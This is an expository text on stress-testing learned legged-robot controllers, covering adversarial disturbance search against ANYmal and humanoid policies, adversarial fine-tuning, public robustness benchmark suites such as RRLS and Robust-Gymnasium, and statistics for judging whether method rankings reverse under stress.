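Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot falls only after six consecutive half-second pushes in a specific sequence, each from one of eight directions. Six random pushes have a 1 in $8^6 = 262{,}144$ chance of matching that sequence. A 20-second episode has 35 places where the sequence could begin, so 1,000 episodes have about a one in eight chance of containing it. If the sequence needs ten pushes, the chance drops to about 1 in 35,000.

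Rapidly changing random forces also tend to cancel out. If a random force on a freely floating 50-kilogram robot changed 50 times a second, with every value between −100 and 100 newtons equally likely, it would typically change the robot's speed by 0.16 metres per second over one second. A steady force of 100 newtons would change it by 2 metres per second in the same time.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling and varied its starting pose. The median of five trained policies fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the policy used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

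Policies fall more often early in training, and often from similar poses. Uesato and colleagues used the training records to fit a network that predicts the probability of a fall from a given starting pose. Their search draws a batch of ordinary starting poses, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats until the robot falls. The search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, it was 61 times as fast as random testing.

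The same predictor can help estimate how often the robot falls. The tester draws ordinary poses but runs each one only with probability $f(x)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is usually about one half. Dangerous poses then make up too much of the sample, so each fall gets a smaller weight the more likely its pose was to be chosen:

$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{f(x_t)^\alpha}$$

Here $T$ is the number of episodes, $C_t$ is 1 if the robot fell and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the average of $f(x)^\alpha$ over ordinary poses. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as $f$ is never zero for a pose that can cause a fall. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

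This search controls only the starting pose. It can't push the robot two seconds later in response to how it is moving.

### An adversary that acts at every step

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained adversaries that can find disturbances random tests miss. They froze a walking policy and made it part of the simulation, then used PPO to train a second network against it. At every control step, this adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and outputs a disturbance.

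They attacked two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simpler one is blind and has no memory. It walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the adversary pushed its base with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The other policy, which Miki and colleagues published in 2022, has a memory and receives terrain heights. A team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in underground environments. Against this policy, the adversary had three channels:

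| Channel | What the adversary sets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Requested speed forward and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commands | Requested turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Observations | Error in roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Forces | Force on the feet | ±15 N |

The adversary could change each value by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so moving from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. Shi and colleagues did not let it alter joint readings because modern joint sensors have negligible errors.

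The adversary's training maximizes

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-1 + r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - \lambda\prod_i \lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty$$

where the sum runs until the robot falls or hits the ground with its base. The −1 is a penalty for every step the robot survives, so a quick fall costs the adversary least. But early in training the adversary may never cause a fall, and a constant penalty gives it no indication of which disturbances come close. The auxiliary reward provides one:

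$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = c_1\,g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3\sum_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\right)$$

The value $g_z$ measures tilt. It is −1 when the robot is upright, 0 when it lies on its side and 1 when it is upside down. The middle term rewards shaking, measured by roll and pitch speed, and the last rewards joint torques above a soft limit. In one set of experiments, the weights were 0.1, 0.05 and 5. With these weights, the adversary's reward is −1.1 per step when the robot is upright and not shaking. It is about −0.39 when the robot leans 30 degrees, rolls at 2 radians per second and has one joint torque 10% over its limit.

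Poorly chosen weights can reward the adversary for keeping the robot up. If a robot could keep walking with a joint 30% over its limit, for example, the adversary would receive about 0.4 per step for as long as the robot stayed up.

The last term in the objective keeps the disturbances smooth. Without it, the adversary tended to switch back and forth between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. For each layer $i$ of the adversary's network, $\lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty$ is the largest total of absolute weights feeding into any one unit. The product over all layers limits how much the output can change when the input changes. If the product is 9, for example, a change of 0.01 in every observation can change an output by at most 0.09. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises a large product.

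### What the adversary found

Shi and colleagues first tried four standard push tests on the blind policy: a constant force, random forces that changed every two seconds, maximum forces in random directions that also changed every two seconds, and a single 0.2-second impact. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate under such random pushes at about 0.3%. The learned adversary, with the same force range, made the robot fall every time.

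The adversary could change its force at every control step, though, while the random forces changed at most once every two seconds, so part of its advantage might come from speed rather than learning. Two other experiments suggest that speed is not the main reason. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons, changing five times a second, still failed against a learned adversary with the same maximum force. And when Shi and colleagues limited an adversary to five changes a second for a comparison with people, it still succeeded.

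For that comparison, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics tried to knock over the blind policy in simulation. They used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 newtons along each axis and to override its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and only three made the robot fall. In those three volunteers' successful attacks, the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, respectively. Against an adversary without access to the joint readings, it lasted 1.38 seconds. That figure excludes the adversary's training time, so the comparison doesn't show that people would do as badly with equal practice. But engineers often check a new policy with a similar amount of manual pushing, which usually missed the weakness here.

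The policy from the DARPA challenge fell on flat ground in simulation when the adversary controlled only the commands and an orientation error of at most 3 degrees. Shi and colleagues then ran the attack on a real ANYmal, where they could alter both inputs in software. The robot lost its balance, and an emergency stop prevented a full fall. When they scaled the orientation errors down to at most 2 degrees, the policy withstood the attack in simulation and on the robot. However, they only rescaled the output of an existing adversary, and one trained with a 2-degree limit might have found a sequence that worked.

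Within these limits, attacking only the commands, the orientation or the feet did not make the policy fall, but attacking any two together did, as did attacking all three. Testing each channel separately would therefore have missed these failures, just as separate sweeps miss failures caused by combinations of payload and weak motors. With wider limits, attacking a single channel might also have been enough.

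On stairs, the adversary first turned the robot into a vulnerable position at the edge, then made it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first.

Controllers without neural networks can have such weaknesses too. Under the same limits on commands and orientation errors, Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot whose controller plans its movements with a physics model.

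### Why negating the walker's reward failed

An obvious way to reward an adversary is to give it the negative of the walking policy's reward. Shi and colleagues tried this, and the robot never fell. They also removed parts of their own reward one at a time:

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the walking policy's reward | 320 | No |
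| No penalty for each step survived | 280 | No |
| No tilt and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

The walking policy's reward covers more than staying up, including matching the commanded speed, lifting the feet and limiting torque. A robot that walks badly can earn a negative reward at every step, whereas a fall ends the episode and yields zero from then on. Suppose the policy receives −0.2 per step for walking badly. An adversary with the negated reward then gains 0.2 per step, or 100 over 500 steps, but only while the robot stays up. Its best strategy is to make the robot walk badly without falling.

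On Hopper, by contrast, the survival bonus makes the reward positive on nearly every upright step. A fall loses the policy future reward, so negating the reward does encourage the adversary to cause one. Before using a negated reward, a tester should calculate how the policy's total reward after a fall compares with its total for slow or clumsy walking.

### Are these sequences realistic?

An adversary sees the robot's state and picks the most harmful error at each moment, so the exact sequence it finds may be extremely improbable. By that argument, the attack on the DARPA policy provides little information about a policy that rarely fails in the field.

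Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's estimated orientation with motion-capture data while the robot walked on flat indoor ground, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. Errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground and after pushes, so the adversary's errors are realistic in size. The smoothness penalty and the rate limit also keep the shape of those errors closer to the measured curves.

Real errors may also line up with the gait more often than independent noise would. The estimator works from the robot's own motion, and its errors grow when a foot slips or something hits the robot, which is also when the robot is least stable. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found harmful observation errors for two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. These errors followed a periodic pattern that may match the robots' steps, and ANYmal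 collapsed within 1.5 seconds. If an estimator's errors also repeat with every step, they could match such a pattern by chance.

The attack shows that errors of a realistic size can make the real robot fall. It needed errors above 2 degrees, close to the indoor peak, at the right moments and together with harmful commands. Those commands come from an operator or a navigation program, and nothing coordinates them with the estimator's errors. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but did not estimate how often the failures would occur.

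A tester can narrow this gap by varying a sequence that makes the robot fall. The tester can shift it by a tenth of a second, shrink it by 10% and add a little noise, a few hundred times each, to see whether similar sequences also cause falls. The tester can also replay recorded estimator errors at random points in the stride. With a statistical model of those errors, the tester could weight each fall by its probability, as Uesato and colleagues did for starting poses.

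Trials with a humanoid give indirect evidence that such weaknesses matter outside simulation. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked policies for the Unitree G1 with an adversary that can alter observations, actions, PD gains and joint torques but is penalized for each step on which it does so. In a simulated run, it did not intervene on flat ground but did when the robot was about to climb stairs. A policy trained with random disturbances from the same range succeeded in 94.4% of trials under random disturbances and in none under attack. After training against the adversary, the success rate under attack was 95.7%.

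They then walked a real G1 over slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, with 20 trials on each. The policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of the 100 trials, and the one trained against the adversary succeeded in 90. Training against the adversary evidently helped with ordinary disturbances too, since nobody chose the ones in these trials to make the robot fall.

### Repairing the policy with the attacks

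Shi and colleagues also used their adversary to repair the DARPA policy. They continued training its existing networks with the original reward. The robot faced the learned adversary, this time using all three channels, in 5% of cases and the usual random disturbances in the rest. They kept the adversary's share low because constant attacks can make a policy overly cautious.

They then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy. None made it fall, either in simulation or on the real robot, with orientation errors of up to 0.1, 1, 2, 3 or 5 degrees. Retraining the adversary is essential because the old one had learned the old policy's weaknesses, so its failure would show only that those attacks no longer worked.

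The repair did little harm to normal walking. Across four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. Average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton-metres, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance when disturbed, while the repaired one stayed upright.

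One round of fine-tuning against an adversary is not always enough. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained the blind policy with pushes mostly from the front and back. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, the policy resisted those pushes, but a second adversary exposed a remaining weakness to pushes to the right. Fine-tuning against that adversary as well improved resistance on both sides.

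Training can also concentrate on dangerous situations without an adversary. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, trained a network to predict future collisions and dangerous tilting, then gave the policy more practice on terrain and random events with high predicted risk. The realism objection is weaker here because the program only reuses conditions that ordinary training can produce. In a simulated test weighted towards difficult terrain, ANYmal's failure rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative way of choosing training conditions. With six training runs each, that difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. On the real robot, lower-leg collisions fell by 63%, and they fell in all three pairs of training runs.

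### What a failed search is worth

An adversary that finds no failure does not prove that a policy is safe. In the reward comparison above, two of the five searches found no failure in a policy that the other three toppled. Search methods also differ in strength, as the attacks on Walker2d's observations showed. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an existing attack made a simulated four-legged robot slightly unsteady, while a new one with the same limit on its errors made it fall.

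Even a successful search usually finds only one kind of failure. Shi and colleagues found that their adversary learned a single strategy in each training run, so they changed the reward weights to find others. One adversary made the robot's body hit its own front leg, and another overloaded a knee motor.

Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, searched for terrains that make a robot fail in different ways. Their program describes each terrain with 64 numbers and sorts it by how the robot fails there, for example by stumbling, drifting off course or hitting the ground with its pelvis. It keeps the hardest terrain it finds for each combination of problems. It runs every terrain 20 times from slightly different starts and lowers the score of terrains with inconsistent results, which filters out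 chance failures.

For a simulated Cassie, the search took about eight hours on two graphics cards and produced 930 terrains, 598 of which caused a pelvis collision. One terrain showed that the robot consistently turned to one side on a narrow platform, but only at a particular width, so a tester with a few hand-built platforms would probably have missed the problem. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares several programs that search for failures in learned policies and likewise recommends combining methods with different strengths.

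In the test of the repaired DARPA policy, the adversaries altered orientation readings but not the policy's 208 terrain-height inputs, which can also be wrong. All the learned policies in the study controlled ANYmal, so the 5-degree figure does not carry over to a humanoid or even to another four-legged robot. For each attack limit, Shi and colleagues report only whether the attack failed, not how many independently trained adversaries they tried.

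A search that finds no weakness is stronger evidence of robustness if the same search has found a known one. The tester can plant a weakness, as Shi and colleagues effectively did by leaving sideways pushes out of training, and check that the adversary finds it. The tester can then run the unchanged search against the policy of interest, with at least five random seeds and several sets of reward weights, and report every run. If all the adversaries find the planted weakness and none can topple the policy of interest, a weakness of similar size in the same channels is unlikely, though a smaller or differently shaped one could still exist.

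## Using a published test suite

A published test suite makes it easier for laboratories to compare results, because everyone can run the same disturbances on the same simulated robots. This is difficult with adversarial attacks, since each laboratory attacks its own robot and chooses the limits within which the adversary searches for that policy's weaknesses.

A suite usually fixes the robot models, the parameter ranges and the code that applies each disturbance. Most suites also include published scores for several training methods, called baselines. The user still decides how to train the policy, which conditions to run, how many training seeds and episodes to use, and often what counts as success. Two papers that use the same suite can therefore report quite different tests.

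### Three suites compared

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which changes masses and friction in six MuJoCo tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* covers more than 60 tasks and can also disturb observations, commands and rewards. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) used a third suite, safe-control-gym, to compare disturbances at different points in the control loop (*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*).

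| | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | safe-control-gym, as Glossop and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant, a humanoid that stands up, an inverted pendulum | Gymnasium's MuJoCo bodies, a Unitree H1 humanoid, robot arms and hands, and others | Cart-pole and quadrotor |
| Channels | Masses and friction, or forces on body parts | Observations, rewards, commands, body shape, gravity, wind | Observations, commands, outside forces |
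| Severity | Fixed range for each parameter | Chosen by the user, with examples | From mild until the methods fail |
| Metric | Average and lowest return over a grid | Average return, shown as curves | Average reward per step |
| Baselines | TD3, domain randomization, M2TD3, RARL, NR-MDP | PPO, SAC and several robust, safe and multi-agent methods | PPO, SAC, RARL, RAP |
| Repetitions | 10 training runs, 5 episodes per condition | Usually 3 training runs for a single robot | 25 episodes per condition |

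Neither RRLS nor Robust-Gymnasium tests delays, so the Real-World RL suite is a better starting point for those.

### Average and worst-case scores in RRLS

RRLS can vary one, two or three parameters of a body at once. These are the ranges for Hopper in the three-parameter version:

| Parameter | Normal value | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 1.00 | 0.1–3.0 |
| Torso mass (kg) | 3.53 | 0.1–3.0 |
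| Thigh mass (kg) | 3.93 | 0.1–4.0 |

The program divides each range into evenly spaced levels and tests every combination. With ten levels per parameter, for example, it tests 1,000 versions of Hopper. The suite's average and worst-case scores cover all these versions.

These versions don't include the normal Hopper, because its torso is heavier than the upper limit. Every test uses a torso at least 15% lighter than normal, so none measures how Hopper would carry a payload. A user should add the normal body and, if payloads matter, some heavier ones.

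Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods, all based on TD3, with the same network design and five million training steps. Ordinary TD3 trained only on the normal body. Domain randomization trained on bodies drawn from the test ranges, while M2TD3 used an adversary to look for the most harmful values in those ranges. The adversary in RARL applies forces to the robot, and the one in NR-MDP alters its commands. These are the average and worst-case returns for three of the bodies:

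| Method | Hopper, average | Hopper, worst | Walker, average | Walker, worst | Ant, average | Ant, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 733 | 69 | 2,965 | 114 | 2,600 | −124 |
| Domain randomization | 1,688 | 245 | 4,611 | 1,318 | 7,501 | 20 |
| M2TD3 | 1,193 | 274 | 4,311 | 2,214 | 5,577 | 2,323 |
| RARL | 276 | 170 | 2,493 | 360 | 4,651 | 960 |
| NR-MDP | 340 | 6 | 1,501 | 16 | 4,198 | −745 |

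Domain randomization had the highest average return on all five bodies tested, and M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return on all but HalfCheetah. M2TD3's worst-case lead on Ant is far too large to be due to chance. But on Hopper it leads domain randomization by only 29 points, and the standard deviation across training runs is over 130 points for both methods.

All five worst-case returns on Hopper are far below the 1,000 for standing still, so the robots must have fallen early. The paper's main results hide this because they rescale each return $v$ to

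$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\rvert}$$

On this scale, TD3 always scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 whenever it beats TD3, even if its robot falls almost immediately. The scale can also magnify chance differences. On the stand-up task, M2TD3's worst-case lead over TD3 is less than a third of M2TD3's standard deviation between runs, but it still counts as a full point. The unscaled returns in the paper's appendix are easier to interpret.

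The results also show that robustness to one kind of disturbance can help little against another. NR-MDP's Walker policy scored 5,170 against the adversary it had trained with, which altered its commands, but only 16 under the worst combination of friction and masses.

### Ant with stronger gravity and wind

A Robust-Gymnasium user chooses a task, a channel, a type of disturbance and its timing. One example multiplies gravity in the Ant task by 1.5, from 9.81 to 14.715 metres per second squared, and sets the wind to 1.0.

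The wind probably does very little. In normal air, a wind of 1 metre per second exerts a pressure of about 0.6 newtons per square metre, which is too weak to matter much even for the 0.91-kilogram Ant. MuJoCo also sets the air's density and viscosity to zero by default, so the wind exerts no force unless the user changes at least one of them. Users can check whether changing the wind changes the robot's motion.

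In another version, gravity depends on the episode number $i$:

$$g_i = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

Gravity then moves between its normal value and double that, completing a full cycle every 12 to 13 episodes. A test of ten consecutive episodes covers only part of the cycle, so its average gravity could be from 13.5 to 15.9, depending on where in the cycle the test starts. Fixed gravity levels make it easier to compare two policies fairly.

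*Robust Gymnasium* reports that OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did significantly worse on Ant with varying gravity and wind than without these disturbances. But the disturbances were also present during training, as in most of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' delay experiments, so this was not a stress test. The library's post-training evaluation option allows stress tests by introducing disturbances only after training.

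The paper ran such a test with PPO on HalfCheetah, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or commands. The return fell as the noise increased, and it fell faster when training had not included the noise. In a test on Ant, larger disturbances to the commands, applied once every 50 steps, also lowered PPO's return. The smallest disturbance was 0.01 on commands that range from −1 to 1, which should hardly affect a walking robot. There were about three training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

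The library can also use a large language model to choose the disturbances. The program sends the language model the observation and reward from Ant, with instructions to alter the observation slightly if the reward has risen. This harmed PPO more than random numbers between 0.2 and 0.8 did. However, the language model has no access to the policy's network, so this option doesn't replace the attacks and trained adversaries described earlier.

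The paper plots its results but gives no table of values, so users can't check precisely whether they have reproduced a baseline. It also seems to label the formula for Hopper's changing body shape as Walker's, so it is safer to take settings from the code.

### Disturbing the observations, commands or body

Glossop and colleagues' main results are for a cart that balances a pole. They also tested a quadrotor drone, but no walking robots. They trained policies with four methods, PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP (a version of RARL with several adversaries), without the test disturbances. They then disturbed the observations, the commands or the pole with random noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse or a repeating wave.

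They concluded that the policies were more robust to disturbed commands than to disturbed observations or outside forces. Impulses were an exception, because even a large impulse in the observations did little harm, while those in the commands made the policies fail.

The conclusion also depends on how we compare severity. The disturbances to commands are in newtons, while those to observations are in metres, radians and their rates of change. Even two forces of 1 newton aren't equivalent if one acts on the cart and the other on the top of the pole. For a fairer comparison, a tester could measure the typical error in each channel on a real robot, then test every channel at one, two and four times that error.

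RARL and RAP had no clear advantage over the methods trained without adversaries. RAP did best with random noise in the commands, and RARL was slightly ahead under a lasting force on the pole. PPO did best with a lasting step in the observations or commands, and kept a nearly perfect score with a step of up to 5 newtons in its commands. The same ranking may not hold for walking, where feet slip and land at the wrong time.

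The score may hide failures because it divides the total reward by the actual length of the episode. A policy that drops the pole after 50 of 250 steps loses nothing for the missing 200. Reporting the share of episodes in which the pole stays up would reveal these failures.

Training with noise rarely helped either. PPO and RAP usually did best in noisy tests when trained with little or no noise, and observation noise during training reduced their scores to almost zero. But in Raffin and colleagues' experiments, SAC learned to tolerate noise on one sensor, so the effect evidently depends on the algorithm, the task and the noise.

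### Newer suites for humanoids and muscle-driven bodies

Chen and colleagues' library, RobustRLlib, includes a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The 31 test conditions are normal flat ground, normal rough ground, six conditions inside a reference range, eighteen on its boundary and five outside it. For friction, for example, the range is 0.2 to 1.1, and the outside test uses 0.1. For link masses, the range ends at 1.3 times normal, and the outside test uses 1.5 times.

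This arrangement separates interpolation from extrapolation only for the three methods trained with randomized conditions, because the other two, including ordinary PPO, were trained only in normal conditions.

*MSK-Bench* (2026) tests full-body models driven by simulated muscles. Its tasks include balancing and locomotion, with noisy observations, noisy commands and changed dynamics. Its four main baselines share the same observations, rewards and termination rules. It has a separate rule for success, so a model doesn't pass merely because its episode continues. The overall scores exclude an additional jumping comparison, which uses a more lenient rule.

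A later revision of the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption, so it makes sense to check their disturbance code as carefully as one's own.

### Unsuitable ranges

A suite's test ranges can be too mild to separate two methods. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares training methods on a simulated TOCABI humanoid with a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. At the upper end of the randomized ranges for joint damping and friction, an existing method reached 0.63 metres per second and the new one reached 0.72. With added joint stiffness, which was not modelled in training, the existing method reached 0.06 metres per second and the new one 0.36.

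A suite with only the first test would have shown a modest difference. But the stiffness test was chosen for the same paper that proposed the new method, so it may favour that method.

A limit can also be mild for one body and severe for another. In a separate set of tests, RRLS applies forces of up to 3 newtons along each axis to parts of the body. That is a third of Ant's weight, but Hopper's torso and thigh alone weigh more than 70 newtons. Its mass tests raise one of Ant's leg masses from 0.04 to as much as 3 kilograms, more than three times the mass of the whole standard robot, so a failure at that extreme has little practical meaning.

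Chen and colleagues instead use four levels of severity. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they change gravity, body shape and motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in both directions. Scores run from 0 for a poor reference policy to 100 for a good one. Across all their tasks, some of which don't involve walking, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe.

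An average over all four levels would hide this trend. Each level also combines increases and decreases, so the most severe one includes motors at both 60% and 140% of normal strength. A policy that fails with weak motors but succeeds with strong ones would get a middling score, so users should report the two directions separately.

### Grids that miss the worst condition

Suppose a Hopper policy falls only when friction is between 0.45 and 0.70. With ten evenly spaced levels from 0.1 to 3.0, the nearest are 0.42 and 0.74, so the tester would miss the weakness no matter how many episodes they ran at each level. If the tester instead drew 1,000 friction values at random from the same range, about 86 would be between 0.45 and 0.70.

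More than half of the ten levels are also above 1.0, far from the low friction at which performance usually drops.

A grid can also make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of falling in each of 1,000 conditions, and the tester runs five episodes in each. By chance, it will fall at least three times in about nine of the conditions. Those low scores would look like serious weaknesses, even though the policy is equally likely to fall in every condition.

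The tester can address both problems by running 100 new episodes in each of the ten worst conditions and also testing points halfway between those conditions and their neighbours. The new results give a fairer estimate of the worst case, although the search could still miss a weakness elsewhere.

### Tuning a method to the public test

Anyone can run a public suite after every change to a method and keep the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the method may perform better on the suite's test ranges than on similar ones, even if no policy was trained on the test conditions.

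RRLS goes further by offering the same ranges for training and testing. Zouitine and colleagues trained domain randomization and M2TD3 within the ranges they used for testing, but trained ordinary TD3 only on the unchanged body. This comparison is legitimate if a user knows the range of conditions in advance and wants to cover it, but it doesn't show how the methods would cope with unanticipated changes. The mass and friction ranges also come from the paper that introduced M2TD3. A test with other ranges would be stronger evidence, though the shared ranges don't make M2TD3's success suspect.

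RRLS makes such a test easy to create because it can change the masses of Hopper's lower leg and foot, which the standard ranges do not vary. A developer could tune the method on the standard ranges, fix every setting, and then run a single test with new lower-leg and foot masses. A colleague should choose those masses and keep them secret until the test.

### Baselines with less training data

The baselines in a suite don't always get the same amount of training. Chen and colleagues trained SAC-based methods for one million steps and most PPO-based methods for two million. But they trained ATLA and ATLA-SA, which train PPO against an adversary that alters observations, for about five million. ATLA-SA then led the 16 methods in the test of disturbed observations and commands.

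Chen and colleagues kept the original settings for ATLA, whose inventors had also compared it with PPO trained for two million steps. This reproduces the earlier comparison but keeps its unequal amounts of training. ATLA-SA also has a memory, which ordinary PPO lacks. We therefore can't tell how much of its lead comes from the adversary, the memory or the extra training. Training PPO for five million steps, with and without memory, would help separate these effects.

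Methods trained for the same number of steps can still differ in computing time. On Walker2d, two million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while one million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours. A report should give the step count and computing time for each method, along with the number of settings the developers tried, because a carefully tuned new method will often beat a baseline with default settings.

Before adding a new policy to a published table, the user should retrain one of the baselines and run it through the same test. In RRLS, ordinary TD3 averages 733 on Hopper's three-parameter test, with a standard deviation of 382 between training runs. If several retrained TD3 runs average 2,000, the software version or the disturbance code probably differs, and the published scores are not a fair comparison.

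## Comparing controllers when score and robustness disagree

In the RRLS results, domain randomization had the highest average returns and M2TD3 had most of the highest worst-case returns, so the better method depended on whether the user compared average or worst-case returns. A paper needs more evidence to claim that a controller with a lower benchmark score overtakes its rival once conditions change than to claim only that it is more robust.

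### What counts as a reversal

Let $D_0$ be controller A's score minus controller B's in the nominal environment, and $D_1$ the same difference in the stress test. The ranking has reversed if $D_0$ is positive and $D_1$ is negative. Both differences must be statistically significant, each in its own test at the usual 5% level. If A and B tie in the nominal environment and B wins the stress test, B is more robust, but there was no ranking to reverse. If A leads by 20 points in the nominal environment and by 5 in the stress test, A has lost more than B but is still ahead.

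For a claim about training methods, the scores have to come from independently trained policies. With $m$ policies per method and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ between them, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{m}}$$

With five policies per method, a difference has to be roughly 2.3 to 2.6 standard errors to pass, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

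A bootstrap can replace the formula. A program draws five policies at random from each method's five, allowing repeats, and recalculates $D_0$ and $D_1$. It keeps each policy's nominal and stress scores together, because a good training run often does well in both. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of each difference's values form its interval. Chen and colleagues resample their training runs this way. With only five policies per method, the intervals tend to be too narrow.

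Kendall's τ compares whole rankings. For every pair of methods, we check whether the same one leads in both tests. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs change it, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. With three methods, half of all possible orderings give a τ of −1/3 or lower, so τ alone can't establish anything.

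Noise also lowers τ. If ten methods are equally good, both rankings are random and τ will usually be close to zero, although no real reversal has occurred. To check for this, a tester can rank the methods twice in the nominal environment, using a different half of the training runs each time. If τ between those two rankings is only 0.5, a τ of 0.4 between a nominal and a stress ranking, each based on as many runs as those halves, is little evidence of a real change.

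### Three methods on six tasks

Packer and colleagues' 2018 study shows how easily an apparent reversal can arise. They compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two schemes meant to cope with varying conditions: EPOpt, which concentrates training on the worst episodes, and RL², which gives the policy a memory of earlier episodes. They combined each scheme with both algorithms. Of the six tasks, only HalfCheetah and Hopper involve walking. The other four are balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum and holding a single pendulum upright.

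Packer and colleagues gave every task a default version with fixed parameters, a random version that drew them from hand-chosen inner ranges, and an extreme version that drew them from the outer ranges. They trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and averaged the scores over five complete repetitions.

They report three scores:

- Default: train and test on the default version.
- Interpolation: train and test on the random version.
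- Extrapolation: the geometric mean of three success rates, for policies trained on default and tested on random, trained on default and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme.

On Hopper, PPO with an ordinary feed-forward network scored 85.54% by default, 39.68% in interpolation and 10.36% in extrapolation. The policies behind the 39.68% had trained on varied Hoppers, so these scores don't show one frozen policy getting worse. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean, which exaggerates the last drop. For example, hypothetical success rates of 60%, 2% and 9% have an ordinary mean of 24% but a geometric mean of 10%, and a single zero would make the whole score zero.

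These are the results for the three best feed-forward methods, averaged over the six tasks, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.14 ± 6.07 | 76.63 ± 1.48 | 63.72 ± 2.08 |
| PPO | 78.22 ± 1.53 | 70.57 ± 6.67 | 48.37 ± 3.21 |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.40 ± 8.05 | 85.15 ± 6.59 | 59.26 ± 5.81 |

The order by default score is EPOpt-PPO, PPO, A2C, and the order by extrapolation score is A2C, EPOpt-PPO, PPO. Only one of the three pairs, EPOpt-PPO and PPO, keeps the same order, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

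Neither change of order passes both tests. PPO and A2C are tied by default, with PPO ahead by only 0.08 points, but A2C leads by 15 points in extrapolation. That lead is 8 standard errors and is the only difference that clearly isn't chance. EPOpt-PPO leads A2C by 7.3 points by default and trails it by 4.5 in extrapolation, but both differences are only about 1.4 standard errors. (We use $m = 4$ in the formula because the published standard deviations divide by five instead of four, as we can tell from entries where only one run succeeded.)

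However, nearly all of this gap comes from one task. On Pendulum, PPO with this network succeeded in 0% of default episodes and had an extrapolation score of 0, while A2C scored 100% and 90%. PPO never learned the task, so it had no skill to lose when the conditions changed. We can recalculate the averages from the results for each task:

| Tasks included | Score | A2C | PPO | EPOpt-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
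| All six | Default | 78.1 | 78.2 | 85.4 |
| All six | Extrapolation | 63.7 | 48.4 | 59.3 |
| Without Pendulum | Default | 73.8 | 93.9 | 82.5 |
| Without Pendulum | Extrapolation | 58.4 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
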